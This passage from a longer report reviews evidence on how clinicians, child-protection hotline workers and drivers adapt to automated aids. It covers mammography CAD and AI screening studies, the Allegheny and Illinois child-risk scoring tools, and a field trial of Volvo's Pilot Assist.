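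This design may overstate CAD's benefit. Radiologists who know a second look is coming may read a little less carefully the first time, and cancers they would have found without CAD are then counted as its detections. The marks were mostly false alarms, and the radiologists rejected 97.4% of them.

### Accuracy after seven clinics adopted CAD

In a paper published in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues studied what happened when ordinary clinics adopted CAD. They collected 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado, and used cancer registries to find which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare the same clinics before and after.

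| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer whom radiologists cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | No |
| Women called back | 10.1% | 13.2% | No |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | No |
| Women with cancer whom radiologists flagged (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | Yes |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | Yes |

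The patients and radiologists at these facilities were much the same before and after, so a change in either is unlikely to explain the result. Fenton's team also compared CAD readings with unaided readings across all 43 facilities. The estimated probability that a radiologist would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a cancer-free one was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

### The objection that radiologists were still learning

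In an editorial published with the study, the radiologist Ferris Hall suggested that one possible flaw was the "failure to assess the time it takes to adjust to computer-aided detection" (CAD). A commentary in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging compared the radiologists to teenage drivers, whose accidents are evidence about novices rather than about cars, and argued that the researchers should have added data up to 2005 and sorted the radiologists by their experience with CAD. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, quoted Stamatia Destounis, who worked at a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, and pointed out that the radiologists with CAD were also less experienced in mammography generally.

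The objection was reasonable, since the seven facilities had used CAD for only 2 to 25 months. Fenton told Ridley that the average was 18 months and that "a learning curve that lasts 18 months is important in its own right". The study's figures support him. The facilities read 31,186 mammograms with CAD, and at the new rates they called back roughly 970 more women and did 90 more biopsies than they would have at the old rates. These women went through the extra recalls and biopsies whether or not the radiologists later improved.

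Fenton also said that leaving out the first three months of CAD use made no real difference. Radiologists using CAD had 32% lower odds of clearing a woman who did not have cancer in the full data, and 38% lower odds with those months excluded. If early inexperience had caused the lower odds, excluding those months should have narrowed the gap.

His last argument was weaker. The team had tested whether CAD's effect changed over time and found no sign that it did, but the test used calendar months rather than the time since each clinic had started using CAD. With only seven clinics, the test could easily have missed a slow improvement.

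Critics had other complaints too. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* notes that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms, and that different radiologists had read the mammograms with and without it. In Diagnostic Imaging, Nishikawa, one of the critics, said the accuracy curve looked incorrect to him. Fenton replied that earlier, more favourable studies might reflect CAD used as directed, whereas his showed how radiologists used it in ordinary practice. This matters for the learning explanation because more practice will not necessarily correct radiologists who have settled into using a tool the wrong way.

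### What later data showed

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, extended the data to 2006 and to 90 facilities in seven states, with more than 1.6 million mammograms from 684,956 women. Twenty-five facilities had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months, nine months longer than in the first study.

Radiologists using CAD had 13% lower odds of clearing a woman without cancer. If they would have cleared 90% of such women unaided, they cleared about 88.7% with CAD. The same calculation for the 2007 study gives about 86%, so the harm was smaller in the later data. Some of that improvement may be due to learning, though newer software or a different mix of clinics could also explain it. CAD still did not clearly improve detection of invasive cancers (odds ratio 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to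 1.24), and the cancers found with it were not at an earlier stage.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) ran a more direct test in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists flagged 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, and cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, to allow for a learning curve, changed none of these comparisons.

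Across the three studies, the increase in false alarms fell from three percentage points to about one and then to none, but there was never a clear gain in cancers found. Radiologists may have learned to ignore the software's marks. If so, by the end of the learning period they were reading about as well as they would have without the software.

Radiologists may even have read mammograms worse with CAD. Lehman and colleagues studied 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. These radiologists flagged 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. Deskilling cannot explain this gap, since it would have made CAD look better. Lehman and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible growth if CAD had not marked it, which is automation bias, as in colonoscopy. The comparison is still shaky because the radiologists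 may have used CAD for harder cases, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about a result from a subgroup.

### Why clinics went on using it

Payment rules help explain why CAD spread despite this evidence. In 2001, three years after the FDA's approval, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased what it paid for CAD. In 2008, a year after Fenton's first study, radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In the clinics that supplied Lehman's data, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

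Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year. Insurers paid whether or not CAD improved the reading, so clinics would have lost income by dropping it and could keep it without ever showing that their radiologists had finished learning. In a 2015 commentary on Lehman's study, adapted by MDedge, Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare's coverage of CAD.

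Clinics did have some favourable evidence. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial in 31,057 women, tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two radiologists. AuntMinnie reported that the results were comparable. This is useful to countries where two radiologists read every mammogram, but it does not show whether CAD helps the radiologist in an American clinic where only one reads each mammogram.

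### Modern AI in German screening

Newer systems learn from millions of mammograms, and the evidence for them is better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, they and a head radiologist discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back.

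The AI was made by the Berlin company Vara, where some of the study's authors work. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist and had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it. The software thus enforced an order that the FDA had only asked CAD users to follow, in which radiologists make their own reading before they see the marks.

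In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. After statistical correction, radiologists in this group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, a gain of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The alerts were far more useful than CAD's marks. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their verdict in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. By Lehman and colleagues' most optimistic estimate, CAD produced 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every extra cancer.

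Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Most of the extra cancers found in CAD's early years were also of this kind. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women who received them.

### When radiologists choose which cases to read with AI

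The correction matters a great deal because radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the AI software. While the study was running, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group, so a simple comparison would have been biased against the AI.

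The researchers dropped their original analysis plan and weighted the examinations instead. They estimated the chance that each examination would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. If a pair of radiologists read 100 examinations with the normal tag, 90 with AI and 10 without, each of the 90 would count as 0.1 of an examination and each of the 10 as 0.9, so both groups would total 9. Examinations that the pair would almost always have read with AI, or almost always without it, count for little.

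Before weighting, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Weighting more than doubled the gain in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including a test with a sham intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. The gain in detection is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain than it would be from a randomised trial of the same scale.

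It also leaves open whether seeing the AI's tag made radiologists less careful. Among examinations the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations (1.3 per 10,000). Those in the control group, who did not see the tag, found 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000). Radiologists who trusted the tag might well find fewer cancers, but chance could just about explain the difference, and both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a discussion. Nobody yet knows how many cancers each group missed.

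### Results by time since introduction

Eisemann and colleagues say their data come from a learning phase and expect that results may change as radiologists get used to the AI. They do not report how results changed as each radiologist spent more time using the system. Any such change would have been hard to interpret because Vara updated the software ten times and the AI models three times during the study.

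In a smaller study, *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (2025), Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues used annual audits from an Israeli mammography unit that introduced an AI system in January 2021. The unit found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in 2019, 7.2 in 2020 and 9.3 in 2021. The researchers expect the gains to last or grow once "the adaptation period" is over.

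The audits are a poor basis for that forecast. About half of the unit's mammograms were for women who already had a reason to be examined. Among women aged 50 to 74 who came for routine screening, the rate fell from 3.2 to 1.8 per 1,000, but that fall is based on only nine cancers in 2021, so it may mean little as well. The researchers could not tell which cases the radiologists had used the AI on, and a single average for the first year cannot show whether performance changed during that year.

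### A silent trial in London

Google tested its mammography AI in England's National Health Service (NHS) without letting anyone act on its answers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran the system on 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS screening services. It flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed over the following 39 months, while the first human reader had flagged 43.7%. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%.

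The researchers then connected the system to two London services with 12 screening sites, from November 2023 to February 2024. It read 9,266 new cases while the radiologists worked as usual. The AI gives each mammogram a score, and scores past a threshold count as a recommendation to call the woman back. The team had set the threshold using older NHS data, mainly from 2016.

After about two weeks, they found that it was badly off.

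| Share of women flagged for recall | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team had aimed to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the human reader's. Resetting the threshold achieved this at the first service but not at the second, where the AI's rate was still more than five points higher.

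The AI ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well on the new cases as on the old ones, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on both. But the images and the clinics had changed. Some sites had newer X-ray machines, and in the old data the AI had flagged 10.9% of women examined on one such model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, particularly at the second service.

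An error like this can cancel out the benefit of the system. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated that replacing one of the two readers of each mammogram in Norway with AI would save 3.3 person-years of radiologists' work annually. If the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional examinations would take up 4.6 person-years.

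### How a silent trial separates a faulty system from an inexperienced reader

In the silent trial at the London services, the AI flagged two to three times as many women as the first human reader. Nobody had seen its answers, so staff inexperience could not have caused the excess. The fault had to lie in the system, its settings or the images it received. Had the services used the AI as a second reader from the first day, staff would have had to settle many disagreements, and could easily have blamed their own unfamiliarity with the system and waited for the problem to pass.

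The same logic works after launch if the organisation keeps recording the AI's answer for every case, separately from the final decision. Suppose two clinics each run a silent trial and then launch the same AI. The invented figures below are the number of women without cancer flagged for recall, per 1,000.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, before launch | 40 | 40 |
| AI alone, silent trial | 50 | 50 |
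| Radiologists with AI, first month | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone, first month | 50 | 90 |

The figure rises from 40 to 70 at both clinics. At clinic A, the AI gives the same answers as it did in the silent trial, so the rise comes from how radiologists respond to them. At clinic B, the AI's own rate has nearly doubled, perhaps because of a new X-ray machine or a software update, so training the staff there would not remove the cause.

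Clinic A still has to find out whether its radiologists lack experience with the AI or have settled into a bad way of using it. It can test this by randomly staggering their start dates. If radiologists who started in January are back to 45 by April, while those starting in April are at 70, practice is helping. If both groups are at 70 in April, practice isn't helping, and the clinic should change the training or the way the software presents its answers. The CAD clinics also started on different dates, but not at random. Fenton's team knew when each clinic adopted CAD but not what the software marked on each mammogram, so they had to infer its influence from the radiologists' decisions.

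In a silent trial, nobody calls a woman back when only the AI flags her, so the researchers cannot tell at the time whether the flag was a false alarm or an early cancer that the radiologists had missed. In the old NHS data, the AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, so some of its apparent false alarms in London may turn out to be correct. The London run also included only 73 cancers, and recall rates varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues wanted a longer run to judge whether the system was stable.

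A silent trial also cannot reveal problems that arise only when people use the software. The German radiologists switched away from the AI software for suspicious cases partly because, unlike their usual software, it could not enlarge all four images at once. Vara added this feature during the study.

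## Child-protection hotlines: faulty scores in a newly introduced system

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer system scores the risk to children whom callers report to the county's child-protection hotline. A fault made some of the scores wrong and lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after staff began using the system. Hotline staff went against many of the wrong scores without knowing about the fault. In the London silent trial, by comparison, Google's team noticed within about two weeks that its AI was flagging too many women. Illinois gave up a system similar to Allegheny's in December 2017, after it had rated thousands of children as almost certain to be killed or badly injured and had given no warning about some who died.

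### The Allegheny tool and its fault

When someone reports possible child neglect, a call worker takes down the details, looks up the family in the county's databases and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The databases hold hundreds of items on a family, such as earlier reports and criminal records, too many for a worker to go through on every call. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, condenses them into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20.

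Two statistical models produce the score. One estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the family. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

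The live database queries sometimes returned zero when the record held another value, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. Once the county had found the problem, the score each worker should have seen could be recalculated. Researchers could then study how trained staff made real decisions about children when some scores were right and others wrong, a situation they could not ethically have created themselves.

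### How decisions changed at introduction

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out calls that workers had no choice about, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle. After the introduction, they investigated 71% of calls with a correct removal score of 18 or more, up from 58%, and fewer low- and moderate-risk calls. The increase came in the month of introduction and lasted, so the decisions show no early dip or slow period of adjustment.

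The new choices seem to have been better. The share of investigations that ended with the county offering the family services or linking the report to an already open case rose from 37% before the tool to 44% afterwards. The caseworkers who visit families do not see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*). The comparison has no control group, though De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no other change in policy or in the calls at the time.

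### Whether workers corrected the wrong scores

| Calls after introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a shown score of 11–15 | about 30% |

Workers were nine percentage points less likely to investigate a call with a mistaken label than a labelled call in general. The 66% rate for labelled calls includes those with mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls was slightly larger. Workers were about twice as likely to investigate a call with a middling score if that score should have been higher. If they had shown pure automation bias, the rates in each pair of rows would have matched. They also did not ignore the score, as some judges came to do with theirs.

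The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose score was mistakenly low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers could have produced these figures without spotting the errors. A family with a wrongly low score still had a worrying record and perhaps a worrying allegation, so a worker who never looked at the score would have investigated that family more often than one with a quiet history. The workers' use of other information protected children from the fault but did not alert anyone to it.

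Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. If the score's value made no difference, it cannot explain why the investigation rate for these calls rose from 58% to 71%. Perhaps having any score made workers look harder at the records.

The recalculated scores may also contain information that arrived after the original scores. If an investigation added to a family's record, it could raise the recalculated score and make the original look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that records changed as cases developed, for instance when staff identified a different perpetrator, but they think this altered the scores much less than the fault did. If they are wrong, the workers compensated for the fault less well than the table suggests.

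### Whether experience helped

The call workers of 2016 had learned to judge families without a score, which might explain how they coped with the fault. If so, people hired later would cope less well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this on 14,475 calls from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 junior workers who had started after it and 49 temporary workers.

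After adjustment for the type of allegation, the family's make-up, the month and the supervisor, workers were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate a call if its score was too low than if it was correct. If the score was too high, they were about 4 points less likely to investigate. Workers thus caught far more of the errors that could have left a child in danger than of those that could have led to a needless investigation. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about avoiding the first kind.

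Experience made no visible difference to how well workers compensated for scores that were too low. On calls without the mandatory label, such a score raised the chance of investigation by 14 percentage points among senior workers, 15 among junior workers and 14 among temporary workers. On labelled calls with scores that were too high, senior workers made larger corrections, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

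This is fairly good news about new staff, with two qualifications. First, junior workers generally followed the score more closely. On otherwise similar calls, a score of 20 rather than 1 raised the chance of investigation by about 15 percentage points for senior workers and 21 for junior ones. Second, Kawakami and colleagues found that staff discussed puzzling scores in an open office, so newcomers may have relied on the judgement of colleagues who remembered working without the tool. An office where all those colleagues had left might do worse.

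Cheng and Chouldechova left out the first four months, so their study cannot show how anyone behaved in the first weeks. During those months the tool could not score families with no earlier record, a problem the county fixed by December 2016. Staff could easily notice a missing score, but the wrong scores looked like correct ones, and that problem lasted more than two years longer.

The fault also distorted the evidence about racial disparities in workers' decisions. Among families with the same displayed score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate if the call concerned a Black child than if it concerned a white child. But scores for white children were more often too high. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for which scores were wrong, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, which could be chance. An auditor with only the displayed scores would have blamed the staff for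 a disparity that came largely from the software. Cheng and Chouldechova add that race may still affect decisions in other ways, for example through the history in the records.

After the repair, workers' decisions followed the score much more closely. Each additional point on the score was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of investigation while the fault was present, and 1.9 percentage points between February and December 2019. We would expect this from calibrated reliance, but the county had also changed the model in 2018, partly by adding the type of allegation, so the repair may not explain the whole increase.

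### What workers used besides the score

Kawakami and colleagues spent roughly 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors after the repair, when the tool had been in use for about five years. The workers relied mainly on the details of the allegation and on what they could learn about the family's situation.

In one case, staff overrode a high score because the tool's data on the child included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they chose to investigate despite a low score because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child. Workers also discounted long strings of reports when they thought separated parents were reporting each other out of spite, because each report could raise the score. One worker disregarded a parent's criminal record after seeing that the last ten years were clean.

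De-Arteaga and colleagues had guessed that workers compensated for the fault by checking the score against the caller's account and the databases, where the correct information remained available. The interviews support this guess but do not prove it, because the researchers did not see anyone handle a call during the fault.

Workers knew little about the tool. Before its introduction, they had a three-hour training session on what it was and how the county had built it, but few of those interviewed could recall learning which facts it used or how much each one counted. The county had deliberately limited this information, fearing that workers might enter data selectively to get the score they wanted. So the workers taught themselves by guessing scores before looking at them, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

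### Why the fault lasted although workers were overriding it

A worker who overrode a wrong score improved the decision for one family but did not fix the software. To discover the fault, someone had to notice that the overrides had a common cause, and several features of the system made this unlikely.

Staff routinely overrode the score, which was meant to be only one consideration, and did not investigate about a third of the calls labelled mandatory. A worker who disagreed with a score had no reason to suspect a broken query, because the caller's story was usually enough to explain the disagreement. The screen also showed only the score. If it had listed the inputs, someone might have seen "earlier reports: 0" beside a family they knew well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this might have exposed the fault, but warn that workers might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the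 original records.

Staff needed approval and a written reason to leave a call with the mandatory label uninvestigated, but they could investigate a low-scoring call without special approval. Most of the wrong scores were too low, so staff probably made the most common correction without leaving a written record.

Averages would not have revealed the problem either. Suppose 200 calls in a month get a score of 12, which is right for 100 of them and too low for the other 100. Workers investigate 30 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, roughly the rates that De-Arteaga and colleagues found. The combined rate is 45%, the same as for the whole hotline, so nothing looks wrong. An analyst would see the problem only by dividing the calls by something the tool should already have accounted for, such as whether the family had earlier reports on file. If the tool had accounted for those reports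 correctly, investigation rates should not differ so much between families with the same score.

The county could also have recalculated a sample of scores each week from the stored records and compared them with the scores that workers had seen. That check doesn't depend on anyone's judgement and would have caught both scores that were too high and scores that were too low.

By the time of the interviews, staff had become less willing to disagree with the tool, and workers thought they did so less often than before. An analytics team discussed at monthly meetings how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One supervisor said they wanted to avoid being accused of "not using the tool". Staff could comment on a score, but several said that they got no reply, or a reply "just explaining to you why the score is actually right",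 and some had stopped commenting.

A small group gave these accounts after the repair, so they are only indirect evidence of why the fault lasted. But they show how an organisation can lose overrides as a warning signal. If managers treat the override rate as a measure of obedience, staff will override the tool less often, whether or not it has improved.

Managers also treated workers' disagreement with the scores as something that would fade with time. Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2018 interview in which a deputy director of the county's human services department described getting workers "to trust that a score on a computer screen is telling them something real" as a process. The deputy director was talking about workers who concentrated on the immediate allegation rather than on a child's risk over the next two years, which was a real difference of opinion. But some of the scores were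 still wrong in 2018. There is no sign that the managers' attitude delayed the repair.

### When the advice suddenly gets much worse

The Allegheny fault was mild, and people may cope less well with a severe one. The closest test is the chess study that Liu reanalysed, in which the AI adviser suddenly became much less reliable. Over the ten rounds after the change, players kept on average less than 40% of their earlier performance. Of the 48 players whose earlier performance was high enough for a loss to be measured, only four got back to 90% of that level in the last five rounds.

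The hotline workers could check a score against the family's records and the caller's account, while the chess players had only the board and their own skill. Professional knowledge may also help people resist wrong advice. In two other studies that Liu reanalysed, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 34% among people judging art, but only from 51% to 44% among people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. The tasks differed, so experience may not fully explain the gap.

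When workers compensate well for faulty scores, results stay respectable while the system stays broken. A collapse in performance like the one in the chess study would have led the county to look for a cause at once.

### Illinois: thousands of alarms and two missed deaths

Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a system from Eckerd Connects, a nonprofit that runs child-welfare services in Florida, and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology. It gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or serious injury within two years. *Predicting Harm, Managing Risk* (Shapiro and Snyder, 2025), a business-school teaching case, describes it as a $366,000 pilot programme launched by the previous director of the state's Department of Children and Family Services.

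In December 2017 the Chicago Tribune reported that the system had given 4,100 children a probability of death or injury of 90% or more. Gizmodo reported that 369 of them had a probability of 100%. The Tribune's reporters wrote, in a passage quoted by The Chronicle of Social Change, that the alerts "alarmed and overwhelmed" caseworkers. The system had not given a high rating to Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle, two children under the age of two who died after several investigations of their families.

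Beverly Walker, the department's new director, ended the programme. She told the Tribune that it "didn't seem to be predicting much" and was not "predicting any of the bad cases". The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Tribune had found data-entry errors in two of the missed cases, and that the system had not linked investigations of a child to those of siblings or of other adults in the home. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) explains that the state's rules also contributed by requiring the department to erase allegations it could not prove.

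The probabilities could not have been right. If each of the 4,100 children had at least a 90% chance of being killed or seriously injured within two years, about 3,700 of them would have been. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) counts 108 deaths in a year among children whose families had recently been involved with the department, including deaths from illness and accidents. The comparison is loose because that count leaves out serious injuries, but the gap is very large.

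In *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, an Eckerd Connects spokesperson explained that a score represented how closely a child's case resembled past cases of death or severe harm, and admitted that the wording on the department's screens had been confusing. The company stood by the model and blamed errors in the state's data. It noted that 4,100 children were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. It said it recommended giving the results to experienced reviewers trained on the model, who would re-examine the cases with front-line staff. In Illinois, the alerts went to front-line caseworkers without that training.

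The model may have been useful despite the flood of alerts and the missed deaths. Suppose that 300 of the 150,000 children will die or suffer serious injury, and that a model flags 4,100 children and catches 150 of the 300. That is about 18 times better than flagging 4,100 children at random, which would catch about eight. But 96% of the model's alerts are false alarms and it misses 150 children, and a newspaper could easily find two of them. To judge the real system, the department needed to know what share of the deaths and serious injuries occurred among the flagged children. Neither Walker's statements nor the company's reply gives that figure. The department could have measured it in a silent trial, before any caseworker saw an alert.

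Even accurate alerts would have done little good in Illinois. The Inspector General, Denise Kane, wrote that private agencies helping families at home had to accept every case the department sent them, including some that had been rated at a 99% probability of death or serious injury. The department provided no extra money for these families, and after the first month its contract paid for only one visit a month. Some investigators and family workers had caseloads 50% to 100% above the limit. Kane thought that the ratings, whatever their statistical merit, should have made someone ask whether the child was safe at home.

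### Why the county kept its tool and the state did not

A comparison of two agencies cannot isolate one cause, but the most likely explanation for the different outcomes is that the errors were in different places. In Allegheny the records were right and the tool misread them, so workers could check a score against the records, and the county could fix the queries without changing anything else. In Illinois the records themselves had errors and gaps, so a caseworker who checked a doubtful alert against them might find the same errors. To fix this, the department would have to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and perhaps get the law changed so that it could keep unproven allegations. Walker's department was considering both changes when she ended the contract.

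The Allegheny score also helped call workers with a decision they already had to make, whether to recommend an investigation. Several workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they used the score, which runs from 1 to 20, to help settle cases they were unsure about. In Illinois, a caseworker told that a child had a 99% chance of death or serious injury had received something close to an emergency call, but had no additional visits to offer. The Illinois system might have lasted despite the same errors in its data if its scores had been less alarming and tied to a definite next step.

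Allegheny's workers distrusted their tool too, so staff approval does not explain the difference between Allegheny and Illinois. One worker told the researchers "I hate it". But the staff had learned to work around the tool, and the public mostly did not see its mistakes. The fault became widely known through a study showing that staff had largely compensated for it. In Illinois, the public learned of the mistakes from a newspaper report that named two dead children.

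Walker also had less to lose by ending the tool's use, because her predecessor, George Sheldon, had awarded the contract without competitive bidding and had resigned in June 2017 amid controversy over contracts for former associates. The tool's defenders had little evidence in its favor. The county, by contrast, had published documentation of its model and let outside researchers examine its decisions, which produced figures showing that more investigations now led to help for families.

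Illinois had good reason to stop sending those alerts to those caseworkers, but much weaker grounds for concluding that the model could not predict anything. Other states, including Ohio, Indiana and Tennessee, were still using versions of the model when Illinois dropped it.

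## Driver assistance: attention over the first weeks

Partial driving automation leaves its operator less to do than a hotline worker, who could check a doubtful score against the family's records and still had a decision to make. The car steers and controls its speed and following distance, and the driver's only task is to watch the road and be ready to take over if the car misses something. Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Ford's BlueCruise all work this way.

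Cars with driver assistance handle almost everything that happens on a motorway, so a driver whose attention slips usually arrives as safely as one who watches closely. Researchers therefore have to film people driving to find out whether their attention changes over the first weeks.

### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance but does not steer. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the middle of its lane. After some training, the volunteers drove as they would in their own cars and used the systems when they liked.

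Cameras filmed the drivers, and software read the dashboard to tell which system was on. Trained analysts marked when a driver had both hands off the wheel or was busy with something else, such as a phone or the car's controls. A behaviour had to last at least half a second to count. The analysis covered only driving on motorway-type roads at speeds above 25 mph, where the video was clear enough to code.

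In the first account, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the Volvo video and recoded all of it. They left out the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks, so *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers only the ten Volvo drivers.

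According to a correction on the IIHS page, these drivers were 17 times as likely to take their hands off after a month as at the beginning, but this seems to mix up two comparisons. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same ten drivers together with two later groups. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers' odds of driving hands-free were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. Their odds with Pilot Assist were about 9.5 times as high as in their first two weeks of using it.

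The table shows the share of driving time each group spent distracted (hands and eyes busy with something like a phone, the car's screen or food) and the share spent with both hands off the wheel.

| Group and mode | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| First group, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
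| Second group, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Second group, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Third group, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Third group, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The first two groups seem to have begun cautiously. In the first two weeks they were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it, so a two-week trial might have led researchers to conclude that the system made drivers more attentive. The pattern reversed as the drivers got used to the system. They chose when to switch it on, so some of the difference between modes may come from the road and traffic conditions in which they used it.

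These figures come from little driving. The first group's usable video includes 1.6 hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour in the last two, so the 6.2% in the last two weeks is less than four minutes of hands-free driving across ten people. The interval around the 9.5-fold rise runs from 2.7 to 33, and the rise in distraction could be due to chance.

The second group drove after a software update that let the car keep steering on stretches where steering assistance used to cut out. They almost never took both hands off the wheel, but the share of time they spent on things like eating and grooming while using Pilot Assist rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. A carmaker that monitored only their hands would have missed this increase.

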